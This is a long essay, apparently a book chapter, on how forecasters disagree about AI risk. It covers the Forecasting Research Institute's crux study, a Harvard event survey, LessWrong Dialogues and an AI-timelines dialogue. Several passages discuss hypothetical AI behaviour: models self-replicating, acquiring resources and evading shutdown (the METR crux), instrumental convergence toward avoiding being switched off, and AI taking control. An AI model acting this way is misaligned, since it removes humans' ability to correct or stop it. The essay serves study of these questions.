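Yudkowsky and Christiano searched for weeks and found one question to bet on, and it hardly tested their theories. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for better questions, and then calculated how good each one was. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025.

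The project grew out of a puzzling result from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the findings with the institute, counted 169 forecasters, including 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting events but usually no special knowledge of the subject. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. FRI rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months.

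Some readers blamed the tournament. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who had taken part, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI designed the second project partly to test whether these critics were right.

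### Who took part and what they did

FRI chose eleven people for each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. FRI began recruiting the concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and then searched more widely. Rosenberg and colleagues gave everyone an alias.

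The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The rest of the time, participants argued on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange became combative. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

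Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 "flash" forecasting questions, which took about ten minutes each, and four longer ones, which took about an hour each. Nearly all concerned whether an event would happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI used these answers to calculate each participant's implied probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

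### How far the forecasts moved

By the end, the median sceptic's forecast of existential catastrophe had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Most participants changed their forecasts, though not always towards the other side's. Five sceptics raised theirs, four lowered theirs, and another raised theirs only to correct a typing error. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

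Three of those six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments: GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than the three had expected. One of them lowered their forecast from 60 to 30 percent partly for this reason. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to AI taking over without causing one, and one gave no explanation. The five-point fall in the median is therefore poor evidence that the sceptics persuaded anyone. In other sciences, about a third of the scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reported that an adversarial collaboration had changed their beliefs.

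### Measuring a crux

A strict crux would overturn someone's conclusion, but FRI used a looser standard that also considered how likely the event was. If AI systems killed large numbers of people in two separate disasters by 2030, the sceptics would become much more worried, but they thought this so unlikely that they did not expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it happened. FRI called such events "red flags" and treated them separately.

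*Value of information* is how much a person expects the answer to one question to change their forecast on another. In an example from the report, a woman gives existential catastrophe a probability of 25 percent. She thinks a possible crux is 20 percent likely to happen, and her forecast would drop to 6.2 percent if it did and rise to 29.7 percent if it did not. She therefore has a 0.2 chance of moving down 18.8 points and a 0.8 chance of moving up 4.7. Weighted by probability, each move comes to 3.76 points, and the two must cancel because someone who expected to be less worried on average in 2030 should already be less worried. She still expects her forecast to move by an average of about 7.5 points in one direction or the other.

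FRI did not measure the change in plain percentage points, because it thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent was often more significant than one from 15 to 18. It used a logarithmic scale. Write *U* for the catastrophe and *C* for the possible crux. The distance between an old forecast *p* and a new forecast *q* is

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

and the value of information is the average distance a person expects to travel:

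VOI = P(*C*) × D(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*))

With base-10 logarithms, these formulas reproduce Rosenberg and colleagues' worked figures. For the woman at 25 percent, the two distances are 0.0536 and 0.0025, so the value is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127.

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.244 to her by the same formula, and no question could be worth more. Her crux is worth about 5 percent of that maximum. When FRI took the single best question for each participant, the median was 5.29 percent of the maximum among the concerned and 9.53 percent among the sceptics. Even 5 percent can correspond to an expected move of seven or eight points. These figures probably overstate how good the questions were, because each participant's best result came from more than thirty forecasts, most of them made in ten minutes,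 and a hasty answer that exaggerated a question's importance would be more likely to rank first.

*Value of discrimination* is how much two people can expect the answer to a question to narrow the gap between their forecasts. FRI measures the gap between forecasts *a* and *b* as D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*). The value is the current gap minus the average gap after they learn the answer. A question with a positive value is a *convergent crux*, and one with a negative value is a *divergent crux*, whose answer should widen the gap.

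Rosenberg and colleagues gave an example of an almost perfect convergent crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and Bob puts it at 40 percent, but both think extinction is 90 percent likely if AI causes a huge economic boom by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives the boom a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. By 2030 they will nearly agree, whether or not the boom happens. FRI was looking for a real question like this.

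### What would change each side's mind

The two groups' best questions had little in common. The table gives the median value of information for several of them, as a percentage of the most each person could learn.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the tournament gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
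| Three of five prominent alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| METR or a similar group finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |

Each side would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. This need not be blind deference, because if, by 2030, someone whose judgement you trust has halved their estimate of the risk, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too. But the result is awkward for anyone hoping the debate will depend on facts about AI, because the question then becomes what would change those other people's minds.

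The five alignment researchers were Christiano, Ngo, Shah, Soares and Neel Nanda, all of whom except Nanda had taken part in the 2021 conversations. For the typical pair, whether these researchers would become less worried was the strongest divergent crux. Riley, who was concerned, put the probability of the catastrophe at 30 percent, and would have lowered it to 15 percent if the researchers became less worried and raised it to 33.8 percent if they did not. Claire, a sceptic who put it at one in a billion, would have kept the same estimate either way. Since both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, Riley and Claire could expect their estimates to end up further apart.

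### The METR question

The best shared crux concerned METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals, which assesses whether advanced AI systems could be catastrophically dangerous. Participants estimated the chance that by 31 December 2030, METR or a project with similar aims would conclude that the most advanced models could devise effective strategies for replicating themselves without human help, acquire resources effectively, and evade shutdown "in the wild". With eleven people on each side, there were 121 possible pairs of opponents. This was the most convergent question for 49 of those pairs, and no other question was the most convergent for more than seven.

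FRI's headline figure comes from the middle-ranked pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To average the last two gaps, FRI combined Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the finding into one, 22.17 percent. It calculated that the answer should remove 5.35 percent of their disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues expressed as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48. But that percentage comes from the logarithmic scale. Averaging the gaps directly in points gives 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7, so the expected fall is about 1 point rather than 1.2.

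The gap would grow if METR found the abilities, because Yael would become much more worried while Blake hardly moved. It would shrink only if the deadline passed without a finding and Yael became a little less worried. Even the small average improvement depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the finding is. If Blake had also said 31.5 percent, the expected gap would have been 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as it was already. On the plain scale, two people who agree about how likely any event is can't expect learning whether it happens to bring them closer on average. That helps explain why good shared cruxes were scarce in a study where the two sides often expected similar things in the near future.

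Other sceptics would have reacted more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent after a finding, but gave a finding only a 1 percent chance. The concerned participants disagreed about what a finding would mean. One would have raised his estimate because dangerous AI would be closer than he had thought. Another would have lowered hers because it would show that people were testing AI well enough to catch the behaviour. James, a sceptic, pointed out that a model might only barely have all three abilities, and that the news would push people to strengthen their safeguards.

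As of October 2026, the question's deadline is more than four years away. An AI system that broke out of a test or copied itself once would be evidence about the answer, but it would not settle the question, which requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities. The third, evading shutdown, is the hardest to define. An evaluator could reasonably count a system as evading shutdown if it could rent computers from several cloud companies and start a new copy whenever someone deleted one. Or the evaluator could insist on something far harder, such as breaking into secured private data centres and continuing to run there. If the deadline passes with no finding, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall from 25 percent to about 22.8 percent.

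### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons why the groups disagreed. One, which critics suspected, was that the groups had not understood each other. In a final survey, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants reported that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for alarm was mostly theoretical. The sceptics described their own arguments in much the same way. They could also explain that the concerned group pointed to rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, and commercial pressure on developers to be careless. They knew about *instrumental convergence* too, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

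FRI counted this as moderate evidence against misunderstanding, which seems right. The test was easier than an ideological Turing test, though, because the researchers compared the lists themselves rather than asking participants whether the other side had described them fairly. Some participants said without being asked that their opponents had misunderstood them. Still, the two groups did better than Hanson and Yudkowsky did in 2008.

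Different expectations about the years to 2030 also explained little of the disagreement. On six questions, the median person in both groups would not have changed their forecast at all. These included whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4 percent a year, whether the US government would require testing before developers deployed AI systems, and whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans. The more informative questions each accounted for perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the disagreement. Together they might account for more, but FRI never asked how forecasts would change if several surprising things happened at once. The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ending up at 1 percent or higher, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent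 forecast already contributes 0.1 percent to their current forecast.

Both groups thought that AI better than humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental tasks would probably exist by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned. Three sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would build AI this capable by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4 percent for the concerned.

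FRI also asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low average well-being. The total probabilities were fairly close, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned. The concerned put 35 percent before 2100 and 1 percent after 2200. The sceptics put 7.6 percent before 2100, 12 percent in the following century and 20 percent after that. So part of the dispute is about timing. But similar totals don't show that the two sides expect the same disasters for the same reasons, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries.

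The two groups disagreed sharply about future economic growth, but the question was not much use as a crux because participants also disagreed about whether fast growth would be a bad sign. The median sceptic gave a 2 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the median concerned participant gave 43 percent. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI well enough to make money from it.

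The last explanation was a difference in outlook that goes beyond AI. Teshi, a concerned participant, said it came down to which outcome a person takes as the default. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. With five independent steps at 50 percent each, the first method gives a 3 percent chance of extinction and the second a 3 percent chance of survival. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than they are.

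Sceptics also gave little weight to arguments with several theoretical steps, and preferred to ask how often comparable things had happened before. Hanson had made much the same argument to Yudkowsky in 2008, and Ngo had made a version of it in 2021. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred this difference between the groups from what participants wrote and from how little either group cared whether the other's experts changed their minds, but FRI did not measure it.

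### Objections to the study

The choice of participants makes this last explanation hard to assess. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who are known for reasoning from past frequencies, so it is unsurprising that the sceptical group did so. A machine-learning researcher who thought the danger exaggerated might have had quite different reasons. People in touch with the funder also helped choose the concerned group. FRI wanted to explain an existing gap between two kinds of people, so it made sense to recruit good representatives of each. It also took care to include people who could argue the case for AI risk well, as critics of the tournament had asked. But we can't infer from the results how common each view is, or why AI researchers disagree among themselves.

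The sample of twenty-two people was also small. FRI found that, after allowing for chance, most of its questions were not reliably better or worse than others, although a few near the top kept their high ranks. It also excluded thirteen answers, about 2 percent of the total, because they were logically inconsistent.

The forecasts about what would follow from an event were even less reliable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question about two deadly AI disasters, their median forecast was that these would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37 percent. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17 percent, lower than their starting point. One person said 90 percent and another said 6. Concerned participants mostly predicted that new policies would not affect their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political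 response to GPT-4. If people are this unsure how they would react, the 5 percent for the METR question is a rough guess.

Another objection is that the central question overemphasised extinction. Someone who expects AI to seize control but leave many people alive would give a low answer despite being just as alarmed. FRI's broader questions partly meet this objection, and the answers show that it matters. The concerned group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times as high for the wider set of disasters by the same date. The two sides still disagreed strongly about a less complete catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median was 1 percent and the concerned group's was 32 percent. Several sceptics insisted that even a 1 percent risk was far too high.

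The 2030 deadline was useful because people would live to see who was right. But it excluded later developments, and the sceptics expected most of the danger after 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues accepted that better questions might exist and invited readers to find them.

### How the tournament's forecasts have scored

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and those on AI seem to have predicted progress too late. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to AI benchmark results that later occurred, and that both groups had badly underestimated progress. The 9.7 percent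 figure is second-hand, but the Olympiad forecasts erred in the same direction.

All eleven sceptics had been in the tournament, but by their own account its results need not raise their 0.1 percent forecast. The median sceptic placed no value on learning whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. Their reasons for doubting extinction had more to do with how hard it is to kill everyone and how slowly society adopts technology. But they also relied on powerful AI taking a long time to take over, and people who expected AI to win a medal ten years later than it did should be less sure of that. The scores therefore seem to weaken their case on timing but not the rest of it.

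### A public event at Harvard

A much lighter form of engagement shifted people's views more. In March 2026 Soares, who had moderated the 2021 conversations and was by then president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies were left largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

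People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22 percent raised theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept their estimate and two lowered it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the differences appeared during the event.

This fits the idea that arguments move people who have not already heard them, which would help to explain why FRI's participants continued to disagree. But the two studies are hard to compare. The lowest of the Harvard survey's seven probability ranges was "under 5 percent", so a sceptic who went from 0.1 to 3 percent would have counted as unmoved. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the people reporting the results had just tried to persuade them. Kestin and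 Soares acknowledged that respondents may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk. The newcomers' confidence in their own estimates rose more than anyone else's after about an hour with a single speaker.

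## Forum dialogues and joint statements since 2023

FRI's median sceptic spent 80 hours on an adversarial collaboration, which few people will do unpaid. In autumn 2023 LessWrong's staff tried a much less demanding format, giving every member of the forum a tool for holding a written conversation with a few chosen people and publishing it.

### The Dialogues feature

Only invited people can write in the body of a LessWrong Dialogue. The person who starts one chooses a title and invites the others. They all type into a shared document and can see each other's writing as it is typed. The staff thought this gave people the main advantage of interrupting, since they can begin answering as soon as they see the point, while the other person still gets to finish. If one participant edits another's words, the edit appears as a suggestion that the other can reject. The 2021 conversations ran in a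 similar way, but they had a moderator and a timetable, and MIRI prepared the logs.

The staff hoped that people would use Dialogues to explain publicly, and at length, how they think the world works. They argued that it is easier to explain something to a particular person than to a general audience, and that readers would get detail they usually hear only by listening in on a conversation. To help people find partners, the staff opened a thread where members could list topics. They also set up a form that only they could read, and offered to introduce people who seemed well matched. The site also began suggesting partners. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, introduced Dialogues on 21 November 2023, together with a week of debate about donations.

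Readers were less keen. In December 2023 a staff member asked users what they thought of the site in a post titled *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*. One user found the dialogues "generally low-quality to read" and thought the good ones were closer to interviews, in which someone with something to say talks to a curious listener. Another called most of them "meh". Someone else complained that the site kept suggesting dialogue partners, with two more appearing after they dismissed the first few and reloaded the page. A few others liked the feature.

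Some members worried more specifically that if one person makes five points and the other answers each at length, the replies soon become so long that both have to summarise or drop some of the points. One member suggested letting a conversation branch, but another pointed out that people often want to answer several branches at once, so the branches would have to rejoin. The result would be close to an argument map, with the readability problems that Cottier, Shah and the MTAIR team had already run into.

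*2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reported answers from 558 of the site's users. Only about 20 percent knew how to start a dialogue, although the button was directly below the one for writing a post. Nearly 65 percent had never published a post, so the low figure for dialogues partly reflects how few members write anything that long. By March 2024 members were directing one another to the button on another member's profile, and later to a separate Dialogues page. The feature survived its first months but seems to have become less prominent, and how many people still use it is unclear.

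### Three forecasts about remote work

The format looked better when the participants had already thought hard about a precise question. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, spent three hours in conversation with three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours forecasting AI. He asked when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra, who had taken part in the 2021 debate on takeoff speed, gave 13. Ege Erdil of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave 40.

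Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from a model that Cotra had drafted and the researcher Tom Davidson had extended. It estimates how much computing power developers would need to train an AI that can do this work, and when they will have that much. In the model, better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Erdil said that if he were sure of the model, he would more or less agree with Cotra. But he gave only a 50 percent chance that in 30 years he would look back and think it had captured most of what mattered. If it had not, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

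This can put the median forecasts of people who nearly agree about a model 27 years apart. As an invented example, suppose the chance of automation within 40 years is 85 percent if the model is right and 15 percent if it is wrong. Someone who gives the model a 50 percent chance of being right then gets a 50 percent chance of automation within 40 years (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5), so their median is 40 years. Erdil's crux was whether forecasts based on computing power leave out something important.

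Cotra thought such forecasts deserved more than even odds. She thought that more computing power could lead to AGI by many routes, and that anyone who had come close to predicting when AI would get interesting, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, had based the prediction on computing power. Erdil replied that he had heard Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. If it happened in 2037, the wait would be about twice as long as Moravec expected, which did not seem to Erdil like a very good forecast.

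He also described his own mistake of trusting an upper limit on the computing power AGI could need, based on how much evolution had used to produce humans. He later noticed that this limit ignored a selection effect, since only creatures whose evolution succeeded can make the estimate. The correction turned out not to matter, but it could have. He said he saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs.

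Kokotajlo thought that doubting a conclusion because it is wild was a poor guide compared with models and debate, and he didn't know how to make progress on that disagreement. It mattered most for Habryka's other question, when humanity would use a thousand times as much energy. A graph in *AI Timelines* puts Erdil's median for this at 2177. The three agreed to concentrate on remote jobs instead, which was probably a good use of three hours, since Hanson and Yudkowsky had spent weeks on a similar disagreement about method without settling it. But Erdil said his suspicion of wild conclusions also affected his forecast about jobs, so they left part of the gap between their forecasts undiscussed.

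### Why Kokotajlo and Cotra were nine years apart

Kokotajlo and Cotra agreed that the first transformative systems would probably be agents built from large language models, with a lot of tinkering. Cotra expected this to take more tinkering and larger models than Kokotajlo did, partly because language models were still poor at *in-context learning*, or picking up a new skill from material in the conversation without further training. She pointed out that when GPT-3 impressed people by translating a sentence into French after seeing a few examples, it already knew both languages and had learned only that the task was translation. She also worried that models behaved erratically when given strange inputs. She thought developers could work around both weaknesses but would need time to do it. Kokotajlo replied that a large group of AI agents needs only to notice its mistakes and recover from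 them. He felt that he and Cotra agreed qualitatively and disagreed quantitatively, which she thought was basically right.

They differed more over how much an AI engineer would help a company like OpenAI. Kokotajlo thought that a remote engineer working at ten times human speed would make research there roughly ten times faster, and he did not think such a system was ten years beyond GPT-4. Habryka asked how this could help if most progress came from bigger computers. Kokotajlo answered that about half had come from better algorithms, and that only this half would speed up so much. Cotra expected the tenfold gain to come later, after companies had reorganised their work around the first such systems. Since 2020 she had repeatedly overestimated how much economic value impressive lab results would produce.

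Habryka suspected that a *compute overhang* exaggerated the difference. In 2023 companies could train much larger models by spending more on chips that were already available. Within a few years they would need new data centres and chip factories, and growth would slow. A small disagreement about how much computing power AGI needs could therefore produce a large disagreement about when it arrives, if only one forecast falls before the slowdown. Cotra put the chance that AI could do the remote jobs within three or four years at about 25 percent, and Kokotajlo's estimate was about twice that.

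Cotra said the difference between 25 and 50 percent was one bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about. The difference is actually about 1.6 bits, because moving from odds of 1:3 to 1:1 takes evidence three times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong. Her point still holds, because two well-informed people could read the same papers, agree about nearly all of them, and differ by that much.

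They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo would add about three years to a forecast for this, and the reply was that multiplying is usually better. He answered that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, not when they extend a trend, and that nobody halves the slope of Moore's law in case of delays. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, two years away, so he had doubled the two years to get 2027. But he saw no reason to double the longer forecasts, which he thought rested more on trends.

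Cotra had said that doubts about any of these points should push a forecast beyond four years. Erdil asked why they shouldn't also push it beyond twenty. She answered that there are many more examples of large society-wide changes in twenty years than in four. Her answer is reasonable, but it appeals to history, as Erdil did.

### The crux about transfer

The most promising crux was *transfer*, the ability to apply what you learned in one setting to a very different one. Erdil expected AI systems to lack this ability for a long time and to fail in bizarre ways as a result. This was one of his main reasons for thinking they would not replace people throughout the economy. He mentioned reports that GPT-4 could not play noughts and crosses properly.

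In the dialogue, Erdil said that one result would probably move him substantially towards the shorter forecasts if he saw it in 2025. Developers would train an AI to learn new video games, using only platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. The AI would then become decent at a first-person shooter, a kind of game it had never seen, after the equivalent of an hour's play.

Habryka was surprised that Cotra did not expect transfer this good within a decade either. She thought AI could speed up research without it. She imagined systems trained specifically on programming that would have instincts for it, much as a grizzly bear is born with an instinct for catching salmon. Lack of transfer would still cause many small problems, so strong evidence of good transfer would move her to something like Kokotajlo's forecast.

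Habryka writes in his introduction that strong transfer would move all three substantially towards shorter timelines. That fits badly with the closing summary, approved by all three, which says that Kokotajlo did not consider it a crux. A successful test would move Erdil and Cotra towards Kokotajlo, but a failed one would give him no particular reason to move towards them, because he expected AI to transform research either way. It was therefore a crux for Erdil and Cotra, but not a double crux between either of them and Kokotajlo.

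### A scenario with numbers attached

Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched six stages leading to superintelligence in 2026 and asked the others how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if each stage happened on time.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 can use a screen, keyboard and mouse | 50% | 28% | 6% |
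| 2. Mid-2024: its developers train it as an assistant that works unattended | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers reportedly get twice as much done | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does basically all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
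| 6. Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI exists | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's odds went from 3:7 to 19:1 between stages four and five, a factor of about 44, while Kokotajlo's and Cotra's each moved by a factor of about 2. Cotra asked why, and the explanation was partly a misunderstanding. Erdil had taken stage five to mean that AI was running the whole company, which he could hardly imagine happening without AGI. Cotra had taken it to mean that AI did the technical research while humans managed it. Erdil said that on her reading his probability would be far below 95 percent and might not change at all from stage four. A reader had happened to notice a similar ambiguity in a node of the MTAIR map, whereas Cotra found this one by asking about Erdil's unusually large jump.

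Cotra warned that the stages were too vague to say for certain whether they had happened. A few years later, Kokotajlo judged that some had, a few months late, and that the world was roughly at stage four. He had said that reaching stage four would make him 90 percent confident of AGI by 2027. But in November 2025, not long after the scenario's date for that stage, his median was 2030. Unless he has since moved it a long way, he did not react as he had predicted. The same was true of some of FRI's participants, and it is a weakness of any method that asks people what would change their minds.

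### How the forecasts moved

In about January 2025, several people reviewed the dialogue as part of LessWrong members' annual review of old posts. The first review seems to be by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, because Cotra, in reply, calls its author Ryan and refers to Redwood's engineers. He thought most of the disagreements were still unresolved, including those about in-context learning, erratic behaviour and Erdil's suspicion of wild conclusions. It was also unclear whether clumsy systems that speed up AI research would quickly lead to more general ones.

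Greenblatt found Kokotajlo's scenario somewhat too fast for 2024 and Erdil's expectations much too slow. Erdil had imagined that in ten years a single AI company might earn $30 billion a year. OpenAI earned $4 billion in 2024, and if its revenue kept tripling annually, it would reach about $30 billion in 2026, three years after the dialogue. Erdil had also suggested that AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and AI did so in less than two.

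Erdil accepted that events had moved faster than he expected and shortened his median from 40 years to 30, or about 2055. He did not halve it, because AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he expected.

Cotra moved further. Around the time of the dialogue, she had launched a programme to fund tests of AI agents on tasks that took experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AI to master these tasks within two or three years, but by the time of her review it looked likely to take between a year and eighteen months. Her forecast was now close to Greenblatt's, which he placed halfway between her old view and Kokotajlo's. Their 2023 medians were 4 and 13 years, which have a geometric mean of about seven years. Another commenter thought she was overstating the progress, and cited an evaluation in which models failed almost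 every hacking exercise that took people more than 40 minutes.

Cotra moved her forecast less because she had expected an AI assistant that could book flights and restaurants to arrive before AI could do hour-long programming tasks. The programming came first, and she was still getting almost no use from AI herself. Kokotajlo replied that he had never expected good personal assistants much more than a year or two before superintelligence, so their absence in 2024 was weak evidence against his view. Cotra thought many people strongly believed that useful everyday products must come long before anything world-changing, that Kokotajlo hardly believed it at all, and that she was in between. She wrote that her forecast would have been the same as his if both the assistants and the fast progress on tests had arrived.

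This is a better crux than most of those they named in 2023. It is also a smaller version of Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky over whether AI would transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Cotra and Kokotajlo came close to it during the three hours of dialogue, when they discussed disappointing products, but the difference became clear only after another year of evidence.

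In January 2025 Kokotajlo still gave 2027 as his median. By the end of the year it was 2030, though for a demanding definition of AGI that may not match the question about remote jobs. Cotra and Erdil had shortened their timelines while he lengthened his, so the gap between him and Cotra had probably shrunk to a few years. All three attributed their changes mainly to what had happened since, or to better models, rather than to anything the others had said.

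Kokotajlo and Erdil also found a possible bet over dinner. Kokotajlo, who designs machine-learning experiments but does not write code, reported that he thought AI assistants would probably be able to replace the engineers he needed within four years, while Erdil thought they probably would not within fifteen. Yudkowsky and Christiano had spent much longer looking for a question that divided them this clearly.

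Greenblatt thought the most important effect of the dialogue may have been letting Kokotajlo try out the scenario exercise. Kokotajlo and others had run versions of it several times since, and participants said it was valuable. They got more out of having to write down the future they thought most likely than out of the discussion, so later sessions were mostly writing. Greenblatt was not sure how many people had changed their minds.

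In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027*, which Rodriguez and Cox report was read by millions of people, including the US vice president. Kokotajlo had already written a year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, so he did not get the idea of writing scenarios from the dialogue with Cotra and Erdil, though he may have learned a better way of using them there.

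### Whether a partner helps

*AI Timelines* shows little sign of the defensiveness that people often complain about in debates, where speakers defend claims they would otherwise drop because conceding looks like losing. Kokotajlo admitted he had been wrong to assume that at least one company would pursue the fastest route to AGI with full commitment. Cotra named him as one of a few people whose views in 2020 had been more accurate than hers. The discussion had an easy start, though, because the participants used much the same model and Habryka opened by asking which of their own beliefs the others would most dispute.

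The temptation also exists when people write alone. In the December 2023 feedback, one user complained that people on LessWrong increasingly wrote as if each text were a move in a battle, and that some of the site's most prominent members seemed impossible to convince. The complaint was about the whole site, where most writing takes the form of ordinary posts.

The staff's claim that a particular partner draws out a writer's reasons has some support. Erdil explained his even odds on the computing model only after Habryka asked him to say more about his thinking. Cotra's view of transfer surprised Habryka, who had assumed the opposite. Erdil's misreading of stage five might have gone unnoticed if he had published his numbers in his own post.

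However, the people who later tried Kokotajlo's exercise valued the part they did alone. Perhaps a partner is most useful once the forecaster has written something specific to ask about. A clear task can make forecasters work out what they expect, but they may not notice that a phrase has two meanings. All of this evidence comes from a few experienced forecasters, and is little guide to what happens when a website pairs two strangers who want to talk.

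### Statements that opponents sign together

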